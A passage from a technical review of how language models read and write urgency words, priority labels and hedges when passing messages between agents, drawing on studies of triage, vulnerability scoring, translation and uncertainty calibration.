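At temperature 0.7, the model still gave only six different medians and, when starting from 89 percent, took no action in 103 of 300 runs, so the pattern doesn't depend on the temperature setting. Tabach tested one model in one simulated workplace and only asked for increases. His results show that one model's readings of degree words are unstable, but they don't show that models from different developers read them differently.

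A similar problem arose earlier in *VoicePilot* (2024), where a GPT model controlled an assistive robot whose speed could range from 0 to 80 degrees per second. The command "move a little faster" sometimes added 5 degrees per second and sometimes 20. The developers got more consistent results by giving the model a speed scale from 0 to 5. They describe this as a design step and give no figures for how often each increase occurred.

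### From a priority label to a place in the queue

Urgency words often reach other software as labels. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads incoming events and marks each new task as low, medium or high priority. The software converts these labels into base scores of 1, 2 and 3. If a low-priority task has waited twice the average time, a 10 percent boost raises its score to only 1.1, far below that of a medium task that has just arrived. The label therefore matters much more than the wait. The instructions define high priority only as "important events requiring timely attention", so the model has to judge what is important and how soon is timely.

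Hospitals use a more precise scale, the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for the least urgent. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), models from five developers assigned these levels to emergency patients. Their agreement with human triage, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.436 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super to 0.598 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Even Gemini chose the same level as the human staff in only 44.3 percent of cases, though all five models were within one level in more than 82 percent.

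All the models also used the top level, level 1, too rarely. Gemini assigned it to 1.6 percent of patients, compared with 16.8 percent in the hospital records, and put 78 percent of the true level 1 patients in level 2. Two agents that share this error could agree on every patient and still leave the sickest ones waiting.

The models differed more in how easily their labels changed. When the researchers changed only a patient's gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its label in 12.0 percent of cases and Nemotron in 43.8 percent. Some of these changes are probably random, and the researchers allowed 5 percent for that. The excerpted results compare each model with people, so they don't show how often two models gave the same patient different levels.

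Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They rate each flaw on fields such as damage to data, using values like "none", "low" and "high", and a formula turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested models from several developers on these fields. For damage to data integrity, GPT-5 was right 78.1 percent of the time, Gemini 75.4, GPT-4o 69.5 and Grok 68.2. The models often confused neighbouring levels, such as "none" with "low" or "low" with "high".

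One such step can change the response. In a worked case in *Narratives Mislead* (2026), reading a single field differently moved the score by up to 1.4 points, enough to turn a "medium" flaw at 6.5 into a "high" one at 7.9. The same case included a report that didn't make clear who could trigger the faulty code, and some models resolved the ambiguity the opposite way from the human reviewers. A precise definition of each level doesn't help when the message omits the fact needed to choose between them.

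### The same emergency in six languages

An emergency message may also be translated before a model judges how urgent it is. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, used ChatGPT to write 100 short disaster scenarios and a translation program to put them into 29 other languages. The smallest version of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, then labelled each scenario on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical". The researchers also translated the model's instructions.

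The table shows the model's labels for two scenarios: a major gas leak in a residential area that requires immediate evacuation, and strong winds that could cause minor damage to property. The second column gives the model's score for translating other crisis texts from each language into English. The researchers regard scores below 20 as a sign that much of the information is lost.

| Language | Translation score | Gas leak | Minor wind damage |
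|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | Critical | High |
| Spanish | 42 | High | Critical |
| Indonesian | 35 | Critical | Low |
| Chinese | 13 | Medium | Not urgent |
| Marathi | 13 | Low | Medium |
| Amharic | 1 | Not urgent | No valid label |

In Spanish and Marathi, the model got even the order wrong, rating minor wind damage as more urgent than a gas leak. But the researchers chose these examples because the labels varied so much, and a typical scenario would look less extreme. Poor translation explains part of the variation. The Chinese version of the gas leak uses a phrase that would normally mean a leak of the atmosphere. But the Marathi version mentions a large gas leak and says teams must go "urgently", and the model labelled it "low", so the model's weak grasp of Marathi is a likelier cause there.

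Eight graduate students also labelled the scenarios, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each read half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people judged urgency consistently across languages and the model did not. Their evidence about people is weaker than this suggests, because the groups used the labels in similar proportions but may not have given the same scenario the same label. The paper also charts how labels changed in translation, but the text and the chart are inconsistent about which half of the chart shows people. No scenario labelled "critical" in English kept that label in translation in either half.

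It is clearer that the model's labels are unstable. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a valid label to at least 80 percent of the scenarios. Results from such a small model tell us little about how larger ones would do, but developers may well choose one like it to sort messages cheaply, or to run on a computer in a disaster area without a reliable internet connection.

### Similar rankings, different cut-offs

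Two receivers may agree on which patient is in more danger but disagree about whether that patient needs an ambulance. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured these two judgments separately, using medical cases from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. That study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, failed to send more than half of the emergency patients to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked models in one query how probable it was that the patient needed emergency care, and in another whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each with three amounts of reasoning.

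The cut-off for sending a patient depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability of an emergency, M the cost of missing one and U the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × U,

which is the same as

p > U / (U + M).

The cut-off is 1/11, or about 9 percent, if missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and about 91 percent if the reverse is true. Yamin and colleagues found the cut-off that best fit each model's probabilities and decisions.

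The models ranked the patients very well. In the main set of 576 cases, a model would give a randomly chosen emergency patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen other patient at least 95 percent of the time. Their decisions differed more. Without instructions about priorities, the models in the main comparison sent between 94 and 100 percent of the emergency patients to hospital, but also between 12 and 28 percent of the others. For the 512 patients who weren't emergencies, that means between about 61 and 143 unnecessary visits, depending on the model.

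The cut-offs the researchers inferred also varied widely, but they are harder to interpret because most models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose one model puts a group of patients at 30 percent and sends anyone above 25 percent, while another puts the same group at 60 percent and sends anyone above 50 percent. Their cut-offs are very different, but both models send the whole group. The difference in unnecessary visits is therefore stronger evidence that the models act differently.

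ChatGPT Health caught only 48 percent of emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients for emergency care unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues blame much of this on too high a cut-off for sending patients. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary visits. But lowering the cut-off would normally increase unnecessary visits too, so the cut-off is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the service did worse than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should allow, and they couldn't test it directly because that version is no longer available.

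Models also differed in how far they followed an explicit priority. With reasoning, the GPT and DeepSeek models came close to the requested balance between the two mistakes. Without it, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their decisions in the requested direction, but by less than instructed. So even if a sender replaces "urgent" with a statement of exactly how bad each mistake is, receivers can still act differently.

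Another agent may have trouble noticing such an error. *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models also assign emergency levels, counted an error as severe when a model gave level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Of the models that made enough severe errors to compare, most were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident.

### Telling a model to hurry

An urgency word can also affect how much work a receiver does on a task. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions with an ordinary prompt, and again with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The table shows the percentage change in answer length.

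| Model | Common sense | School maths | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +0.9 | −8.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −8.4 | −4.9 | −7.8 |
| Llama 70B | −10.4 | −6.5 | −6.7 |
| Qwen 72B | −20.7 | −11.4 | −8.6 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama 70B | −12.9 | −5.0 | −0.8 |
| QwQ 32B | −12.3 | −13.7 | −7.5 |

Urgent wording shortened responses by an average of 10.6 percent for common sense, 8.4 for maths and 5.5 for hard science. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and was slightly higher on the third. The size of the cut varied by model, but the models' usual response lengths differed far more. On the science questions, QwQ with the urgent prompt still wrote about nine times as much as Qwen 72B with the ordinary prompt. The added sentences could also include an explicit request for a quick answer, so the models may have been responding to an instruction to be brief rather than to the urgency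 of the question.

Urgent wording worked better than a number in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026). Agents had to reach a deal before time ran out. Some saw a countdown at every turn, and others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to "act with urgency". The agents with the reminder closed more deals. The researchers infer that the agents' main difficulty was turning the remaining time into a bargaining strategy. But only the reminder told agents how to act, so the comparison doesn't show that vague words generally work better than numbers.

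### "Must", "should" and "high priority"

Words such as "must" and "should" indicate how strongly a receiver is obliged to act, and people and models rank their strength slightly differently. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), people ranked "must" as the strongest of four expressions of obligation, while models ranked it second. Both ranked "should" third.

Internet standards officially define such words, with MUST marking a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested these keywords in written procedures for agents and found that the keywords alone made almost no difference. Results improved once the procedures also spelled out the steps, the thresholds for decisions and what to do in unusual cases. For example, an instruction that the receiver "must" report a serious fault doesn't specify which faults are serious.

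Searches found no study that sends the same request to models from several developers, changes only the label from "low priority" to "high priority" or "urgent", and records what each model does. Yang and colleagues offer "prioritise urgent cases" as an illustration. In the hospital, security and disaster studies, the models mostly assign labels to descriptions, as a sender would, rather than act on labels chosen by another agent. A test of how models act on labels they receive would have to give each model several tasks that compete for time or money, because "high priority" changes nothing for an agent with only one task.

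## Does the message carry the sender's doubt

Even a receiver that interprets hedged words perfectly can't recover doubt that the sender never expressed. The maintenance program might write that the repair is "likely" to finish in time whether its estimate is 55 or 95 percent, so the receiver learns almost nothing from the word. Or it might skip the sentence and fill in a form field, "finishes before backup: yes", which contains no hedge.

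### Comparing a model's words with its confidence

To check whether a hedge fits the sender's doubt, researchers need a measure of doubt that doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. They usually ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers name Woody Allen as a film's director, the model's internal confidence in that answer is 0.9. If only 5 do, it is 0.25. Hedging is faithful when the wording conveys about as much certainty as this measure shows. A faithfully hedged answer can still be wrong, because a model may repeat the same mistake all 20 times.

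Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each claim a in an answer, C(a) is the internal confidence and D(a) is the decisiveness, or how certain the wording sounds to a reader. Both run from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness of the answer is

F = 1 − average of |D(a) − C(a)|.

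The researchers average these scores within each of ten bands of internal confidence, then across the bands, so every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because D is always 1 and C averages 0.5 across the bands.

Wording unrelated to confidence can score above 0.5, although Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as its score. They place "possible" at 0.40 to 0.55, so a model that called every answer "possible" would be off by about 0.25 on average and score 0.75. A model that always answers 50 benefits in the same way in the round-trip test.

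Yona and colleagues found that even strong commercial models often sounded sure when their repeated answers disagreed. The three open models that Eikema and colleagues tested in 2025 were no better. With an ordinary prompt, they scored 0.52 or 0.53, about the same as a model that never hedges. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.60.

Hedges look more useful when judged by whether the answer was right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model's wording separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Like Duan and colleagues, it used AUROC, the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini scored 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and 0.67 when told to hedge if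 unsure. Qwen3 235B rose from 0.57 to 0.71. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model could score well even if all its hedges sounded too confident.

How decisive a sentence sounds is a matter of interpretation, and researchers usually have another model judge it. Tao and colleagues collected human ratings of hedged sentences and found that GPT-5, given the prompt researchers had been using for this task, had a typical error of about 17 points on a 100-point scale. A small model they trained on such ratings had an error of about 7 points. They had first removed ratings far from the average, which makes low errors easier to reach. Still, some of the measured mismatch between a model's words and its confidence may come from the judging model's errors.

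### One hedge at several levels of confidence

A model's hedges could be informative even if they don't mean what people take them to mean. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was near 0.8, a receiver that had learned this could infer the sender's confidence from the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether their hedges work this way.

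The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. For every hedge that appeared at least ten times, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it. They then measured how far that average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The error was 8 to 16 points when the new sentences came from the same set of questions and 12 to 29 points when they came from a different set.

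Part of that error would occur even without a change of task, because confidence varies from sentence to sentence. Subtracting the same-task error leaves the error due to changing tasks, which ranges from 2 points for Qwen3 32B to 15 for GPT-5. So a receiver that had learned from trivia questions how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "perhaps" could be badly misled when GPT-5 did a different kind of task.

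The order of the hedges seemed more stable when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions, since most models then ranked their hedges similarly from one set of questions to the next. Without "no hedge", the agreement fell sharply for most of the models in this table, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Agreement on order | Agreement among hedges only |
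|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 | 21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A receiver can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedged at all, but usually much less from which hedge it chose. In tests by Petridis and colleagues, nearly all models ranked "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" in the right order, but a model that can do this may still not choose among the words according to its own confidence when it writes.

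A model's different hedges also stood for similar average levels of confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8 percent of their mean. With a mean of 80 percent, for example, most of its hedges would stand for between about 74 and 86 percent confidence. Larger models were generally more stable from task to task, but their hedges differed less from one another in confidence. This may partly explain the low errors of the newest Gemini models, 12 and 13 points across tasks, since there is little room for error when every hedge stands for nearly the same confidence.

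### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. The steps are full of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which look like a record of the model's doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the decisiveness of individual steps and compared it with three measures of confidence. The first used the probabilities of the generated words. The second used hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The third generated ten alternatives to a step and counted how many were consistent with it.

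An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 64 percent of a set of reasoning puzzles correctly but only 6 percent of a set of very hard expert questions. Its decisiveness was nearly the same on both, at 0.67 on the puzzles and 0.68 on the expert questions. A reader could not have told from the tone of its reasoning that it was nearly always wrong on the expert questions.

Training a model to reason can also make its wording more doubtful than its internal confidence warrants. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the scores before and after that training, using confidence estimated from hidden states.

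| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level questions | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, competition maths | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, graduate-level questions | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

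The trained models sounded much less sure, but their confidence barely changed. They may have copied DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without the uncertainty behind it. But learning from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always have this effect. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also learned from DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 0.79 on the expert questions, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model built on the same base.

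The three measures of confidence often disagreed about the same text. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on alternative steps. "Internal confidence" may therefore not be a single quantity that a model could put into words. In many handoffs the receiver sees only the final result, so hesitation in the reasoning doesn't affect the receiver, whether or not it reflects real doubt.

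### Choosing a word for a known chance

A sender could hedge badly because it lacks a usable estimate of its own confidence or because it can't match an estimate to a word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the matching step by supplying the estimate. They gave nine models 100 numbers at a time, presented as a forecasting program's output, in settings such as floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. Each model picked one of seven expressions for the chance, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

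How probable something is and how much evidence supports that estimate are separate questions. A 70 percent estimate based on 500 past repairs is more reliable than one based on five, and a receiver might act on the first but wait for more evidence on the second. If the sender writes only "likely" in both cases, the receiver can't tell them apart.

The researchers scored how often a stronger expression went with a higher value, and lowered the score if a model didn't use all the expressions. When the value was a chance, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, Qwen3 32B 0.78 and Qwen3 4B 0.70. The other six models scored between 0.18 and 0.57. GPT-5.4 always gave the same expression for the same chance, whatever the setting, and its choices were on average 8 points away from the values expert guidelines give these words. For seven of the other models, the average error was 24 to 41 points.

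The models also differed in which expressions they used most. Only GPT-5.4, the two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B used all seven expressions for the chance. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 4B relied on fewer, which alone lowers the score. A model that used only three of the seven, in perfect order, would score 0.56, so a middling score doesn't prove that a model mixed up the order.

All nine models did poorly at conveying how firm the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.37, and most models chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" nearly every time. Stating the exact figures in the prompt, so the models didn't have to work them out, made no difference. But the models had little reason to use the extreme phrases in this test. Even the loosest estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been wrong for all of them, and for chances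 near the middle of the scale the firmest had about 1.6. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured firmness by the spread of the numbers, which the models could see.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score for the chance suggests that a large model can choose a suitable word when given a number. It isn't given a number for its own doubt, so it could still hedge badly about its own answers. Liu and Cohan tested GPT-5, not GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether GPT-5.4 does this.

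### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Prompts that ask a model to introspect have had modest results. One tells the model that it is good at judging its own confidence and has privileged access to it. Earlier research found that this prompt made ordinary models somewhat more faithful by human standards, but Liu and Cohan found that it bunched a model's hedges even more closely together. For the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, it left the average faithfulness score roughly unchanged.

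Eikema and colleagues instead trained the models, using a method that doesn't require correct answers. They took 5,654 questions from PopQA and had the model answer each one ten times. For every answer, they counted how many of the others contradicted it, used the count to measure the model's confidence, and added the matching hedge from a fixed table. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers. One version works the hedge into the sentence, and the other adds a short sentence such as "It is likely." at the end.

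| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the larger OLMo model scored 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge in the sentence. After training, its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower across the three sets. Asking the untrained model to hedge had raised its accuracy, and compared with that result the loss was as much as 6.6 points.

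A model that called everything "possible" would score about 0.75, so the scores alone don't show that the trained models choose well among hedges. Their answers are better evidence. The larger OLMo model used all nine hedges in its table. When the researchers sampled its answers to a question about a Woody Allen film, it mostly called Allen "very likely" or "certain" to be the director and called an occasional alternative "almost impossible".

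The training produces some strange messages. On PopQA, more than half of the model's hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible", because its repeated answers so often disagreed. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. That fits its low confidence in the name, but "I don't know" would be more useful to a receiver. A receiver that took "impossible" literally would rule out an answer that the sender merely couldn't confirm.

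Faithful senders can still use different words for the same doubt. In the main table, a confidence of 0.6 becomes "likely". When Eikema and colleagues used a table that maps 0.6 to "reasonably possible" instead, the score was slightly higher, at 0.80. Two developers could therefore each train a faithful model this way, and a receiver would have to learn two vocabularies. A version that gave its confidence as a number scored about the same, at 0.81.

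### A near-tie becomes a tidy query

Better hedging can't help if the message has no room for a hedge. Shi and colleagues, who call this loss of the sender's uncertainty "confidence laundering", describe an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it sends only the most probable query, the message is the same in both cases, even though the agent was nearly certain in the first and almost evenly split in the second.

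Therefore, no receiver, however capable, can tell the two cases apart using only the query, because any calculation based on the same query must give the same result. The receiver needs other information, such as the original question or the search results.

The doubt can also disappear when an agent summarises what it found. In another of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent unsure which one the user means might tell the next agent that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Neither statement expresses the doubt, so nothing in them would prompt the next agent to ask which composer the user meant.

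### How much doubt a receiver could recover

Shi and colleagues argue mainly from such cases, but they also ran a small experiment. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters searched the web and answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled the model uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. A second program then had to predict that label from what the Qwen model had passed to it. AUROC here is the chance that the second program rated a randomly chosen uncertain case as more doubtful than a randomly chosen stable one.

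| What the receiver got | AUROC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone conveyed little of the model's doubt, while a description in words conveyed much more. A receiver couldn't have inferred the doubt from the question's labeled difficulty, because by a strict standard the model was highly uncertain on 78 percent of the questions that HotpotQA labels easy and 77 percent of those it labels hard.

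The percentages of correct predictions are less impressive than they look, because about 79 percent of the questions across all difficulty levels counted as highly uncertain by that standard. If the predictions here were scored against the same labels, a receiver that always predicted "uncertain" would be right about as often as the one that got the description, and more often than the one that got the score.

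A single number could have been enough to predict the label, despite the score's low result. The researchers derived the label from one number, a measure of how scattered the 20 answers were, so a receiver given that number could have predicted the label perfectly. The score the sender passed on must have been a poor measure of its doubt, and a better one might have matched or beaten the hidden states.

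Hidden states are the hardest of these signals to use between companies. One model can't use another's hidden states without some form of translation, and developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders access to them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their receiver was a program trained to detect uncertainty, not an agent deciding what to do next, so the experiment doesn't measure how many mistakes the extra information would prevent. They chose a small model because it is often uncertain, and a stronger model would probably have less uncertainty for its messages to leave out.

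### Which loss is larger

A faithfulness score of 0.52 means that a model's wording and its confidence are 48 points apart on average, with all levels of confidence weighted equally. Training reduced the gap to about 22 points. The gaps in reading were smaller. The four chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested all read "likely" within about 7 points of one another, and GPT-4's reading in the study by Tang and colleagues was 15 points from people's. On these figures, more of the sender's doubt is lost when a model writes the message than when another reads it, which supports the third answer.

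Suppose the word a sender chooses is typically 20 points away from the sender's confidence, and the receiver's reading adds an unrelated error of 7 points. The combined error is √(20² + 7²), or about 21 points. Perfect agreement on what the words mean would reduce it only to 20, while halving the sender's error would reduce it to about 12.

But the comparison is rough. The largest gaps between wording and confidence come from small open models answering obscure factual questions, and a model that is usually sure of its answers would have a smaller typical gap. For some words, readings differ as much as the senders' wording does. Gemini's and Grok's readings of "possible" were almost 42 points apart. Reading errors also tend to be systematic, which the calculation above ignores.

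When GPT-5.4 was given a known chance to put into words, the words it chose were on average 8 percentage points from the expert values. The four chatbots differed by about as much in how they read "likely".

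## Do agents misread each other's messages

When two models read a word differently, or a sender's wording doesn't match its confidence, harm results only if the receiver then does the wrong thing. The direct way to measure this would be to have models from different developers send each other hedged messages and to score the resulting decisions. Three searches of a large archive of research preprints found no such experiment, although they didn't cover the wider web. An estimate therefore has to come from measurements of single models, chains in which a model keeps rewriting its own text, and one study of how five receivers understood the same questions.

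### Adding up the errors

Suppose a sender has a probability p in mind and writes the word w. Let S(w) be the number that the sender itself would take w to mean, and R(w) the number that the receiver takes it to mean. Then

|p − R(w)| ≤ |p − S(w)| + |S(w) − R(w)|.

The left side is the error in what the receiver understands. On the right, |p − S(w)| is the sender's round-trip error, and |S(w) − R(w)| is the gap between the two models' readings. The rule holds because the direct distance from p to R(w) can't be longer than a detour through S(w).

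If a sender estimates 75 percent and writes "likely", but would read that word back as 70 percent, its round-trip error is 5 points. A receiver that reads "likely" as 60 percent is 15 points below the sender's estimate, because the 10-point difference between their readings adds to the round-trip error. A receiver that reads it as 80 percent also differs from the sender's reading by 10 points, but the two errors partly cancel, leaving it only 5 points above the estimate.

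The same limit applies to averages. GPT-5.5 had an average round-trip error of 4.49 points. If a receiver's readings differ from GPT-5.5's by 8 points on average, the receiver's average error is at most about 12.5 points. The 8 points is an assumption, because Petridis and colleagues show how each model reads each word only in charts. With GPT-5.4 nano as the sender and the same assumed gap, the limit rises to about 35 points. Two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by about 33 on average, so this limit doesn't rule out a receiver that does no better than random guessing.

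A high limit doesn't prove that the receiver will be badly wrong. Petridis and colleagues trace GPT-5.4 nano's poor round trips mainly to the step from word to number. When it chose words for numbers, it was about as consistent as a middling model. Another model might therefore interpret nano's words more accurately than nano does. This assumes that the words are well chosen as well as consistent, which the round-trip test can't show.

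The limit has to use the gap between readings of the actual message. If the receiver has its own view of the claim, prior-knowledge bias can make that gap much wider than a test of isolated words would find. The limit also doesn't include any difference between the number the sender put into words and the sender's real confidence.

### One outcome per word

A receiver that gives "likely" a fixed number treats every message containing the word the same way. Suppose the sender takes "likely" to mean 78 percent and the receiver takes it to mean 82. Under the backup rule, which has a cut-off of 80 percent, the receiver runs the backup on every "likely" message but would have postponed it every time using the sender's number. If the receiver instead reads the word as 60 percent, the gap grows from 4 points to 18, but no decisions change because both numbers are below the cut-off. In a system where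 300 of 1,000 messages contain "likely", a difference in how the two agents read the word therefore changes either 300 decisions or none.

The size of the gap between two models' readings of a word gives a rough idea of the risk that a cut-off will fall between them, though it can't predict whether a particular one will. If cut-offs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a gap of 7 points would matter for 7 percent of them. The highest and lowest readings of "likely" among the four chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested were about that far apart. For "possible", the readings were almost 42 points apart, so about 42 percent of cut-offs would fall between them. Real cut-offs are probably spread less evenly, since a developer is more likely to choose 50 or 80 percent than 43. Several common probability words have readings close to those round values.

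A different reading of a word can change the receiver's decision without making it worse, because the sender uses the same word for many different estimates. Suppose the sender writes "likely" for any chance between 65 and 85 percent, with every value in that range equally common. Under the rule, the backup should run only when the chance is above 80 percent, which is a quarter of these cases. A receiver that reads "likely" as 82 percent always runs the backup and is wrong 75 percent of the time, while one that reads it as 78 percent never runs it and is wrong 25 percent of the time. No fixed reading can bring the error rate below 25 percent, because the receiver can't tell from the word which cases are above 80 percent.

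Decisions are less uniform when a receiver's reading varies. GPT-4's readings hardly varied from one ordinary sentence to the next, so it would make the same decision on nearly every "likely" message. A receiver with records about the repair crew may change its reading from case to case, and one running at a high temperature may give different numbers for the same sentence. Some "likely" messages would then fall above the cut-off and others below it.

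### Copying a word or rephrasing it

If every agent in a chain copies the word "likely" exactly, the last receiver sees the sender's own word, so the maximum error is the same after a hundred handoffs as after one. If each agent rewrites the message, every new wording can add another round-trip error and another gap. With the figures assumed for GPT-5.5, each rewrite raises the maximum by 12.5 points, assuming every error goes in the same direction.

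A hedge doesn't drift just because agents assign it different probabilities. Suppose one agent reads "likely" as 70 percent and another reads it as 80 percent. If each then picks the word closest to that value on its own scale, both will write "likely" again. The hedge drifts only if an agent uses different standards for reading and writing, or has habits of style that change hedges regardless of their meaning. In the round-trip test, large mismatches between reading and writing appeared mostly in small models, but the habits of style seem to be more widespread.

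Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models from five developers to paraphrase single sentences. The sentences were 397 scientific findings and 800 statements from radiology reports, half of which the researchers chose because they contained wording such as "suggests". GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the paraphrase or the original sounded more certain, without being told which was which. People disagree a good deal on such comparisons, but its judgments matched the average of 129 people better than a typical individual's did.

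Depending on the model, a single paraphrase changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific findings and 24 to 38 percent of the radiology statements. Across all the rewriting tasks in the study, most models raised the certainty of claims about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific findings and lowered it more often in the radiology statements.

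Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4 percent of the radiology statements, only slightly less than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 29.1 percent. Size seemed to matter a great deal in the round-trip test, though. A model that uses probability words consistently when asked for them might still drop a "may" when asked to rephrase a sentence. Setting the temperature to 0 made the changes more common, so they aren't just random variation.

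The researchers also checked whether models strengthened claims that fit their prior knowledge and weakened claims that conflicted with it, but found no meaningful link for the scientific findings. So prior-knowledge bias may affect how a model reads a speaker's certainty but not how it rewrites a hedge.

### Hedges in long chains

Belem, Wu and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in all. Most of the change in the scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, but changes to the radiology statements kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology statements more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. These figures count how many sentences changed, not how much each one changed, so a change from "may" to "probably" counts the same as one from "may"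 to "is".

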